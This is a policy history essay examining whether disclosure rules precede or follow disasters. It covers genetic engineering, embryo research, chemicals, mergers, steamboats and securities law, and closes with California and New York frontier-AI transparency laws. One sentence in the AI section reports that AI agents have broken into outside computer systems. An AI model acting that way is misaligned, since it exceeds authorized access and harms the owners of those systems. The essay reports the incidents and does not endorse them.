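In Britain, the same worry led to a legal duty to disclose planned experiments. A working party under Lord Ashby reported in January 1975 that the research should continue with precautions, and another under the bacteriologist Robert Williams proposed a code of practice in August 1976. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group first met that December. Laboratories described their planned experiments to the group, which told them what containment they needed. Its members included eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four people representing the public, two from industry and one from the universities. In the summer of 1978, regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 made notification compulsory for private companies as well as universities.

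The "disaster elsewhere" objection is partly persuasive for British rules on genetic engineering. In March 1973 a technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox at work and was admitted to an open hospital ward, where two visitors caught it and died. A government inquiry called for a permanent expert committee to oversee laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. Huzair argues that British policy on genetic engineering grew out of such accidents and did not simply follow the American lead. The American debate was about the risk of an epidemic, but the British one was about the safety of laboratory staff, so unions had seats on the British committee on genetic engineering.

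Huzair is persuasive about the form of the British rule but less so about its origin. Fredrickson records that the Ashby working party had to decide how British science should respond to the American moratorium letter. The dates fit, because the party reported a month before the Asilomar conference. The 1974 act responded to a steady toll of accidents, about 1,000 deaths a year across all kinds of work, rather than to any single disaster. The smallpox deaths probably made scientists and officials readier to accept controls on laboratories, but two deaths are too few to count as a disaster, and nobody had been hurt by recombinant DNA.

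The British rules also became looser. William Henderson, who became the group's chairman in 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and refused the unions time to consult their members. By March of that year the British categories were close to the American ones.

### Embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Its July 1984 report proposed requiring a licence for embryo research, making unlicensed work a crime, and banning anyone from keeping a research embryo for more than 14 days. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research.

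Parliament enacted most of this in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which made disclosure part of a system of pre-market approval. A researcher had to describe the project to a new authority, which could license it only if the use of embryos was necessary and served one of the purposes in the act. Unlicensed work was punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo past the limit by up to ten.

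Whether embryo research had already caused harm depends on one's moral views. No patient had suffered from it, and most of the committee feared what it might lead to without limits. But people who regarded an embryo as a person believed the research was already killing people.

Those opponents nearly won in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned the research. The bill later ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists responded by setting up a voluntary licensing body the same year, and scientists and patients campaigned for a statutory one because they feared a ban. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research under licence rather than ban it.

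The memory of Nazi eugenics, the most obvious disaster elsewhere, does very little to explain why Britain chose to license embryo research rather than ban it. Germany, where that memory was strongest, effectively banned such research in a law of December 1990. Anyone who cites Nazi eugenics as a cause would need to show that it changed particular clauses or votes in Britain.

Since 1996, the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law requires private laboratories to disclose such work or get a license for it.

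### Releasing modified organisms in Europe

On 23 April 1990 the European Community adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms, one for work in closed facilities and one for deliberate release. The release directive required anyone planning a field trial to send the national authority a technical file with an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. The authority had 90 days to respond, and the trial could not start without its written consent. Selling a product made from such organisms also required consent, and other member states could object.

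The feared hazard was a modified organism that would spread and could not be recalled, though none had caused such harm. Denmark had passed the first national law of this kind in June 1986, and West Germany was preparing its own. The European Commission wanted common rules before national ones divided the market. Industry disliked much of the text but had an interest in avoiding a different procedure in every country.

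The United States faced the same hazard, also without victims, and Congress passed no new law. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* describes how NIH began allowing exceptions to its ban on releases in 1978. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal court stopped the test in 1984 because NIH had not properly considered the environmental effects. In 1986 the government decided that existing laws on pesticides, food, drugs and plants were enough, and divided the work among the agencies that enforced them. Companies therefore often needed permission before a release, under laws written for other purposes.

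The disasters in other fields most likely to have influenced the directives are Chernobyl and a warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine, both in 1986. They increased the influence of environmental parties while officials were drafting the directives. But Denmark's law passed less than six weeks after Chernobyl, probably too soon for the accident to have shaped it. A crisis in 1996 had a clearer effect. The British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and public trust in food regulators collapsed across Europe. That loss of trust contributed to the stricter release directive of 2001, which added monitoring after sale.

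### Large mergers

American antitrust law had long allowed the government to sue over mergers that harmed competition, but the companies had often combined before officials could act. In 1957 the El Paso gas company bought a rival pipeline business, and separating them took 17 years of litigation. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of September 1976 required large companies to notify both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before a merger and then wait, normally for 30 days. The agencies could extend the wait by asking for more information.

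This rule was closer to pure disclosure than most of the other cases, because officials could not forbid a merger themselves and had to persuade a court to do it. The filings were secret, and a company that broke the rule could owe $10,000 a day.

The harm that preceded the rule was higher prices and weaker competition, spread over many years. Antitrust officials and their allies in Congress wanted advance notice of mergers, and much of business opposed it. The House had passed a version in 1956. In 1972, newspapers reported that the conglomerate ITT had offered money for the Republican convention while the Justice Department was settling merger suits against it. That scandal, along with Watergate, may have made Congress more willing to restrain big companies, but it concerned political favours, which advance notice does not prevent.

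### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 requires each government to tell the others in advance about its expeditions to the continent, its stations there and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send. The treaty also lets governments inspect each other's stations. The 12 countries that negotiated it had worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme.

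They feared that Britain, Argentina and Chile, which claimed much of the same land, would come into conflict, and that the Cold War would reach the continent. The one notable clash had come in 1952, when Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay without hurting anyone.

Hiroshima surely lies behind the Antarctic Treaty's ban on nuclear explosions. But if the Second World War also gets credit for the duty to announce expeditions, it must get credit for every later agreement between the same powers. The more serious reservation is that the duty fell on governments, so private expeditions were bound only by what each government required of its own citizens.

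A later duty to disclose did follow an accident. In January 1989 the Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso* ran aground near the Antarctic Peninsula and spilled diesel fuel. The environmental protocol of 1991 requires an assessment of environmental effects before any activity. But the spill was only part of the reason for the protocol, which replaced a proposed treaty on Antarctic mining with a ban on mining. Australia and France had begun to turn against that treaty before the spill.

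### The contested case of new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of October 1976 requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before producing a new chemical. Whether the rule arose without a prior disaster depends on which of its origins one emphasizes.

The Toxic Substances Control Act began with a 1971 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised President Nixon. Companies were then bringing about 1,000 new compounds to market each year, and an EPA official later told Congress that 10 to 20 percent of them might threaten the environment. Both chambers passed bills in the next two years but could not reconcile them, partly because they disagreed over how much screening to require before production.

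Several chemical scares followed. In 1974 B. F. Goodrich reported that workers exposed to vinyl chloride, the raw material of a common plastic, had died of a rare liver cancer. In 1975 workers at a factory in Hopewell, Virginia, fell ill with brain and liver disorders from the pesticide kepone, and the authorities closed the James River to commercial fishing. PCBs, oily chemicals used in electrical equipment, were found in rivers and fish. According to Morone and Woodhouse, these cases came up throughout the congressional debates. Senator John Tunney said that with screening Americans would no longer have to "wait for a body count".

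Advance screening was already in the pending bills, so the scares did not create it, but they helped end a deadlock. The clause on PCBs, the only chemicals the act singles out, was a response to the scares. Overall, the scares seem to have sped up the act more than they caused it. The act still followed earlier harm, because pollution had also prompted the 1971 report. One harm raised in the debates was purely a prediction, as scientists had recently warned that the gases in spray cans might damage the ozone layer.

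Notices rose from 38 in 1979 to 1,248 in 1984, but companies filed early to avoid later delays, and only about three in ten of the chemicals went into production. The EPA could spend about one month of one employee's time on each notice. About half of the notices kept some information confidential, sometimes including the maker's name. The agency rejected fewer than 0.4 percent outright, and Morone and Woodhouse could not tell whether companies were holding back dangerous chemicals or the EPA was missing them.

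Manufacturers also did not have to run safety tests before filing. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data. The notice requirement did not apply to about 60,000 chemicals already in use in the 1970s. Congress amended the act in 2016 to require the EPA to decide whether each new chemical is safe before production starts.

### What made the rules possible

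| Rule | Harm before the rule | Who pressed for it | Who had to report | What enforced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American DNA guidelines, 1976 | None from the technique | Molecular biologists | Federally funded researchers | Loss of grants |
| British DNA regulations, 1978 | Two smallpox deaths in 1973 | Scientists and unions | All laboratories doing the work | Prosecution |
| British embryo licences, 1990 | None, unless embryos count as people | The Warnock committee, doctors and researchers | Laboratories and clinics | Prison |
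| European release rules, 1990 | None from modified organisms | The Commission and some member states | Anyone planning a release | Penalties set by each country |
| American merger notice, 1976 | Slow loss of competition | Antitrust officials and legislators | Large companies | Daily fines |
| Antarctic notice, 1959 | Shots fired, nobody hurt | The 12 governments | Governments | Protest and inspection |
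| American chemicals notice, 1976 | Cancers and pollution | Environmental officials and groups | Chemical makers | Daily fines |

In the two clearest cases, recombinant DNA research in the United States and embryo research in Britain, the people who would have to obey the rule asked for it. They worried about what careless colleagues might do and expected that outsiders would otherwise impose something worse. The threat was more concrete in Britain, where the Commons had already voted for a bill to ban the research. The American scientists had only the lawyers' warning at Asilomar that the government would step in. The first bills in Congress came in 1977, after NIH had issued the guidelines.

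Because the government funded the research, NIH could issue the American guidelines without a vote in Congress, and it did so 23 months after the moratorium letter. The British embryo law took six years from the Warnock report. But officials could relax the American guidelines just as easily, and private firms could legally ignore them. The same was true of the later funding conditions on pathogen research.

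Most of the rules required little of established businesses. Genetic engineering had hardly any commercial users in 1976, and the chemicals law required notice only of new products. An Antarctic expedition could be announced by letter. Merger notice is the main exception, because companies had been free to merge without warning and fought to keep that freedom. Even so, the law required only a form and a month's delay, and it did not change which mergers were legal.

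These rules did not all carry weak penalties, however. A British scientist who kept an embryo past the legal limit could go to prison for ten years, a heavier sentence than Kansas imposed for selling unregistered shares. Parliament could be this severe because very few people did the work and most of them supported the limit.

These conditions were missing in the case of the greenhouse effect, which Morone and Woodhouse also examined. By the mid-1980s scientists broadly agreed that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, though not on how fast, and no government had done more than pay for research. Limiting the risk meant imposing large costs on almost everyone, and people in some regions expected to benefit from a warmer climate. A list of adopted rules leaves out hazards like this one, which were feared but not regulated, so it cannot show how often foresight leads to a rule.

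### Good regulation or good luck

Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States by 1988, despite many dire warnings. They counted harm that might kill thousands of people a year as catastrophic. They attributed the absence of catastrophe partly to luck and delayed harm, but also found that regulators had acted more intelligently than their reputation suggested. Regulators had limited the damage an error could do, assumed the worst when unsure, tested risks before relying on experience, concentrated on the gravest dangers and learned from mistakes. They had not used all five strategies for any technology, but came closest with recombinant DNA, for which NIH began with strict rules and loosened them as evidence accumulated.

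This is one way a regulator can learn without a disaster. It works best when an accident can be contained and researchers can test the hazard cheaply. Reactors met neither condition well, so their regulators relied on analysis and wide safety margins. Chemicals were so numerous that regulators mostly waited for harm before acting, which the 1976 act was meant to change.

Events since 1988 have weakened parts of the argument. It included a warning that harm from chemicals might still emerge, and it did. The long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS were on the market decades before the notice duty, and the EPA set the first national limits on them in drinking water only in 2024. Prescription opioids had gone through the approval system that Congress tightened in 1962, and at their worst they killed more than 10,000 Americans a year, partly through misuse. Climate change now does visible damage.

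Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, so the claim that international cooperation on ozone was improbable was too pessimistic. The Option Space reports that the protocol has since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The protocol does not show that a treaty can come before any visible damage, because the Antarctic ozone hole had been discovered two years earlier.

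Recombinant DNA research, their best case, has an excellent safety record, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that the safety protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States. But the early experiments may never have been dangerous, so nobody can tell from the record whether the guidelines would have contained a real threat.

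## How regularly do disasters produce rules, and how good are those rules?

Congress took about eight months to respond to the sulfanilamide deaths and about eight to respond to the anthrax letters. Other responses took years.

| Event | Law or guideline in force before | Main clauses added | Months from event, or its exposure, to law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street crash, 1929 | State laws on selling securities | Federal filing, waiting period, stop orders | 43 |
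| Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Labelling law of 1906 | Safety evidence filed before sale | 8 |
| Thalidomide, United States, 1961 | Filing, with sale allowed by default after 60 days | Approval, trial records, patient consent | 10 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1961 | Registration without a safety review | Safety review and approval | 177 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Construction permit and operating licence | Emergency plans, immediate notice of serious events | 17 for the emergency plans, by agency rule |
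| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary international guidelines | Duty to warn other countries | 5 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Registration to ship listed agents | Registration to possess them, declaration of strains, reports of theft | 8 |
| Paroxetine lawsuit, 2004 | Trial registry without penalties | Compulsory results, fines | 40 |

In all these cases some law or guideline already covered the subject, and the event led officials to extend it. The responses that took less than a year also had an existing text to build on, such as Kefauver's drug bill or the 1999 plan for pathogens. But all these events led to rules, which is largely why people still cite them. A fair estimate of how often disasters produce rules has to include the disasters that produced none.

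### The ginger poisoning of 1930

Jamaica ginger was a medicine made mostly of alcohol, and many Americans drank it to get around Prohibition. The Treasury Department allowed its sale only if it contained enough ginger to taste unpleasant, and agents checked by boiling off the liquid and weighing the solids left behind. Early in 1930 two Boston dealers replaced much of the ginger with tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, a tasteless industrial chemical that passed the test. The chemical destroys nerves, and tens of thousands of people lost control of their feet and legs, many of them permanently. The dealers received a fine and suspended sentences, and Congress did not change the drug law.

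Seven years later, under the same 1906 act, another untested chemical killed about a hundred people and led to the filing duty for new drugs. Ginger had injured several hundred times as many. One difference is that Congress was considering only a narrow bill on canned food in 1930, while a general reform of the food and drug law was pending in 1937. Many of the ginger victims were also poor men who had been drinking illegally, so they received little sympathy, and few of them died. A filing duty was not an obvious remedy either, because the Boston dealers were already cheating the inspectors and were unlikely to have filed honest papers. Two poisonings are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

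### Crashes, scandals and new rules

The record of securities markets is long enough to check how often laws followed crashes. Banner lists six sustained falls in English share prices in the eighteenth century, along with the years in which Parliament considered new regulation. Parliament did so during or soon after every fall except that of 1758 to 1762, and at no other time in the century. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year. Banner nevertheless calls the pattern a trend, "not an absolute rule", because some sharp falls led to no law and some laws were passed without a preceding fall.

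Banner's explanation is that the British and American public has always half suspected share trading of being gambling or fraud. While prices rise, too many people are making money for that suspicion to produce a law, and a crash removes their opposition. If he is right, a crash may teach legislators nothing new about the market, and the ideas behind the law can be much older than the crash. His early examples were mostly attempts to restrict trading, so they are better evidence about new rules in general than about disclosure.

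Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, did something similar for corporate scandals in 26 countries, with records going back to 1800 for some of them. They searched leading newspapers and published histories and had local experts check the results. An event counted as a scandal if the conduct was illegal or widely condemned, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. They left out political scandals and general financial crises. They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new rules, mostly on accounting and disclosure.

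They then ran a lead-lag test, which checks whether one series of events helps to predict another. For each country and year, they recorded whether there was a scandal and whether there was a new rule. They estimated the chance of a new rule from how many of the previous three years had a scandal and how many had a new rule. Including past rules matters because a country that often makes rules will often make one after a scandal by coincidence. They also allowed for income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. Then they reversed the test and used past rules to predict scandals.

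| Estimated chance | If none in the past three years | If at least one in each of the past three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New rule, given past scandals | 16% | 22% |
| New rule, given past rules | 15% | 31% |
| Scandal, given past rules | 21% | 35% |
| Scandal, given past scandals | 16% | 52% |

Scandals tended to come before rules, but the effect was modest. Three straight years of scandal raised the chance of a new rule by six percentage points, while three years of rule-making raised it by sixteen. The link nearly disappeared when the researchers allowed for worldwide trends from year to year. It was absent before 1946, a period that includes the American acts of 1933 and 1934, and again after 1970, perhaps because scandals had become so common that the test could no longer detect much. Britain, for example, had only six years without a scandal after 1970. When the countries were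 tested individually, 14 of the 26 showed the pattern.

The reverse result, that rules also come before scandals, was more robust. Firms may move their misconduct to areas the new rule does not cover, or the rules may backfire. Another possible explanation, from Hail and colleagues, is that regulators can prosecute conduct only after a rule forbids it. For example, Congress banned American companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, and the SEC brought eight cases in the following decade and more than 50 within two decades. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. For disclosure rules, more scandals may be a sign of success, as when GlaxoSmithKline's trial register helped to bring about the Avandia scandal.

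### Votes in Congress after five disasters

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, studied how individual members of the House of Representatives voted after Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State where President Carter declared an emergency in 1978. He used 380 votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had scored as for or against the environment. Fifteen of them came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same subject. He compared each member's votes on those fifteen with the same member's votes on other environmental questions in the same year, so a member's general politics and the mood of the year could not explain any difference.

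On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster votes, and they were also more likely to miss those votes. But support was 15 points higher than usual on the Love Canal votes and 27 points lower on the votes after Chernobyl. Northeastern members moved toward regulation after Love Canal and Bhopal, while southern members moved against it after every disaster except Love Canal. The parties reacted similarly except after Bhopal, when Democrats became 6.5 points more likely to vote for the environmental side and Republicans 16.1 points less likely.

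Kahn attributes the drop in support to disasters changing which bills reach a vote. Sponsors of ordinary environmental bills had voted for the environmental side 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for sponsors of the disaster bills. The disaster bills' sponsors appear to have used the disasters to ask for more. When Kahn accounted for the sponsor's voting record, the drop shrank to less than one point, too small to distinguish from chance.

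His choice of votes probably makes Congress look less responsive than it was. The League leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports, including some of the most direct responses to the disasters. The House passed its oil-spill liability bill by 375 to 5 after the *Exxon Valdez*, and voted 350 to 10 for more money for nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island. Neither vote is among the fifteen, most of which were on contested amendments.

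One comparison avoids much of this problem. The House voted on making the nuclear industry pay fully for accidents in 1975, before the industry's two worst-known accidents, and on a similar proposal in 1987, after both. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from support to opposition and only five switched from opposition to support.

Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2018) found, by contrast, that members of Congress whose districts had been hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental bills the following year. But the change came mainly from members in safe seats and from members with strong environmental records, so here too a disaster seems to have worked partly by making existing supporters more active.

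Disasters can therefore speed up a law without changing many minds. They bring hearings, sponsors and floor time, but the bill may still pass narrowly or fail. *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress*, a press release on Kahn's study, reports his caution that regulation did not shrink after the five events. Love Canal led to Superfund, the large federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The extra attention is also brief. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979–80 and three times in 1987–88.

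### Bhopal and the right to know

The Bhopal disaster in India led to a disclosure law in the United States. On 3 December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked poisonous gas, and more than 2,000 people were dead by the time workers sealed the leak. The following August a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed nobody but sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In December 1985 the US House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 for an amendment that would require companies to report publicly their releases of the most dangerous chemicals.

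President Reagan signed the final version, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, in October 1986, 22 months after the Bhopal leak. Companies had to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they stored, and immediately report dangerous accidental releases. Larger manufacturers also had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they had released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figures in a public database. Before the accident, New Jersey and other states already had right-to-know laws, and a 1983 federal rule required manufacturers to inform their workers about hazardous chemicals.

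The act requires annual reports, which a company can file after production starts, so it is not pre-market disclosure. But it did give neighbours the information itself, which they almost never get from a drug application or a pathogen registration. The database programme was also cheap, costing the EPA $6.6 million in 2004 out of a budget of more than $8 billion. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but companies could estimate their own figures, and in 1993 the agency carried out 836 inspections among about 23,000 reporting factories.

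### Are crisis laws bad laws?

If a crisis mainly clears the way for proposals that are already waiting, the quality of the law depends on what was waiting. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), thinks the result in finance is usually poor. She is a law professor at Yale, and her argument has four steps:

1. After a financial crisis, legislators who want re-election must be seen to do something quickly.
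2. Nobody yet understands what caused the crisis.
3. Legislators therefore take proposals off the shelf that somebody designed for a different problem.
4. The resulting statute is very hard to repeal, even after most people agree that it was a mistake.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It required listed companies to have audit committees made up of independent directors, which reformers had promoted for years. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) counted four studies of how the make-up of audit committees affected company performance, and none found that independence helped. On the fourth step, she points out that Congress took decades to undo the separation of commercial and investment banking that it had imposed in 1933.

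The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the global financial crisis, postponed many decisions by ordering regulators to write some 400 rules. Regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. Romano suspects that delegation on this scale is a way for legislators to take credit for acting and leave the blame to the agencies.

Coffee (2012), a law professor at Columbia, accepts in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that reform comes after crashes but argues that waiting for a calmer moment would mean no reform at all. Investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, so in normal times the financial industry defeats them. Only a crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise them. After the crisis the industry recovers its influence, officials water down the rules and enforce them weakly, and Congress eventually trims the statute. Coffee calls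 this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He concedes that crisis laws often contain mistakes but thinks the industry soon gets them removed, and that the greater danger is losing the useful parts as well.

Coffee and Romano disagree most about what happens after a law passes, and older laws give each some support. Congress softened the liability rules of the 1933 Securities Act little more than a year after passing it, as Coffee would expect. The 2007 law on trial results, which the FDA has hardly enforced, also fits his account. The ban on combining commercial and investment banking fits Romano's. The 1938 drug law fits neither, because Congress made it stricter in 1962.

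Romano's complaint about off-the-shelf proposals fits Kefauver's rule on effectiveness but not the 1938 filing duty, which Congress wrote in response to the elixir deaths. A crisis law can contain both kinds of clause, so it makes more sense to judge them separately than to condemn the whole statute for its timing.

Existing statistics do not show whether laws passed after disasters are better or worse than other laws. Romano (2024) compared American financial laws passed after crises with those passed in quieter times. She found that crises were associated with new legislation and that the crisis laws had a different impact on regulation, but a law can have a large impact and still be a good one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) challenges her account of the causes, arguing that close elections, a giant bank merger and a pandemic have also led to major financial laws.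 Peltzman, Benston and Mahoney estimated the costs or benefits of particular laws that followed a scandal or crash, but did not compare them with similar laws passed in calm times.

Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to reconsider them when it knows more. Expiry dates can also help bring in disclosure rules, because a law that must be renewed every few years creates a policy window without a disaster. Congress passed the rule on trial results, for example, as part of the 2007 law renewing the FDA's fees. The drawback is that the industry can use these windows too.

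### Red flags and steamboats

Rules made before anyone knows how a technology will develop can also go wrong. The usual example is the British Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), Parliament wrote it for steam engines of up to 14 tons, which frightened horses and had already caused some fatal accidents. The act required a crew of three, one of them walking at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, and limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Railways and operators of horse-drawn carriages, which stood to lose business, had lobbied for strict limits. One member of Parliament objected that slow engines would block the streets more than fast ones.

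By the 1890s the same limits applied to light petrol cars, which the 1865 act had not anticipated. An 1878 amendment had dropped the national requirement for a flag but kept the person walking in front. In 1896 Parliament dropped that requirement too for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Critics have long blamed the act for giving France, Germany and the United States a thirty-year lead in making cars. Lindsey repeats the charge without trying to prove it, and it looks exaggerated. The first practical petrol cars appeared in Germany in the mid-1880s, so the act can have held back British petrol cars for only about ten years.

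The speed limits Parliament set were arguably flawed more because they were fixed than because they came early. Parliament wrote exact speeds into a statute and gave nobody the power to change them as engines improved. NIH's early rules for recombinant DNA were also strict, but officials could relax them as evidence came in.

Boilers on American steamboats had been exploding for decades before Congress passed its first safety law, and Congress then needed two more attempts to get the rules right.

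| Disaster | Deaths | Next act | Time to the act | What the act did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | About 150 dead or missing | July 1838 | 73 days | Boats needed a licence after inspection |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | At least 70 | August 1852 | 33 days | Boiler tests, licensed pilots and engineers, set numbers of lifeboats |
| *Sultana*, April 1865 | Probably more than 1,700 | February 1871 | Nearly 6 years | A national inspection service |

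The act of 1838 was a kind of pre-market approval, because an owner needed an inspector's licence before carrying passengers. But local judges chose the inspectors, and they struggled to find people who understood steamboats and had no financial stake in them. The act also did not define a safe boiler or a "suitable" number of lifeboats. The *Henry Clay* had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers when it caught fire on the Hudson during a race. Lindsey infers that an inspector had licensed the boat, because its surviving officers were acquitted of manslaughter.

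The 1852 act was far more precise, specifying boiler materials and requiring a water-pressure test. Congress can hardly have worked out these details in 33 days, so the fire probably sped up work on a text already in preparation. Local officials still enforced the rules. In 1865 the *Sultana* left for the north with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. The boiler exploded near Memphis. More disclosure or stricter boiler standards would have done little to protect them, because the people responsible were already ignoring the rules.

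The law that followed the deadliest accident took the longest to pass, but it was also the one that lasted. The 1871 act created a national Steamboat Inspection Service that could write new safety rules and investigate accidents, with qualified inspectors who could limit the number of passengers. This dealt with the vagueness of the 1838 act and the patchy enforcement that continued after the 1852 act. It also avoided the rigidity of the Red Flag Act, since the service could change many of its rules without waiting for another accident. The service's duties later passed to the Coast Guard, which still traces its marine safety work to the 1871 act.

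## Have disclosure rules for AI come before visible harm?

California, New York and the European Union all adopted disclosure duties for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before any such model had caused a disaster. Legislators acted on forecasts of what the models might soon be able to do. Until the summer of 2026, this made AI one of the clearer exceptions to the claim that disclosure rules follow disasters. AI agents have since broken into outside computer systems, so the rules under debate at the end of 2026 would come after some smaller harms but before the worst ones.

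### The bill of 2024 and its veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of very large AI models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), and a new state board would have overseen them. Arguing for the bill, Wiener said, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

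Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he did not dispute that argument. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action." He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law based on size and cost could give the public false confidence. He also argued that the bill would impose strict standards on a large system doing something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

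Newsom added that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" from AI. Everyday harms from AI were already visible in 2024, and California was passing separate laws about them. SB 1047 dealt with harms that nobody had yet seen, and Newsom and Senator Wiener disagreed mainly about how much evidence a law on such harms needed. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener replied that he still hoped for safeguards before a catastrophe.

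### California's SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) gives two reasons for the law: a report on frontier AI that Newsom had requested from academic experts, and the federal government's failure to pass a law of its own. It cites no accident. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention "concern" that advanced systems could cause catastrophes through hacking, biological attacks or loss of control. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

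Some supporters of California's AI transparency law pointed to earlier harm from social media. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a letter from more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups, which argued that children would be safer if similar rules had existed when social media began. This is weak evidence that harm to children from social media led to the law, because none of the law's main duties would have addressed that harm.

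SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The main ones are:

- **Framework.** A large developer must publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. It must review the document every year and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.
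- **Release report.** Before or at the same time as releasing a new model, a developer must publish its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- **Internal use.** A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The default is every three months, but the developer may set another reasonable schedule.
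- **Incidents.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The release report is a mild form of pre-market disclosure. A company can publish it on the day of release, and no official has to read it first. The Securities Act of 1933, by contrast, imposed a twenty-day wait and let the government stop a sale. SB 53 binds companies mainly by holding them to their own promises. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

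The public learns little about internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

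Business groups opposed SB 53, but it covered few companies, and those were already doing much of what it required. The legislature observed that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and said the purpose was to make this reporting consistent and compulsory. SB 53 resembles the rules on recombinant DNA, which also began with practices that the leading practitioners had accepted. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's approach as building an evidence base for later regulation.

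### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors named the creation of bioweapons and automated crime as the dangers and warned that the policy window for adding safeguards was closing. They were using Kingdon's idea of a short opening for legislation, although no disaster had created this one.

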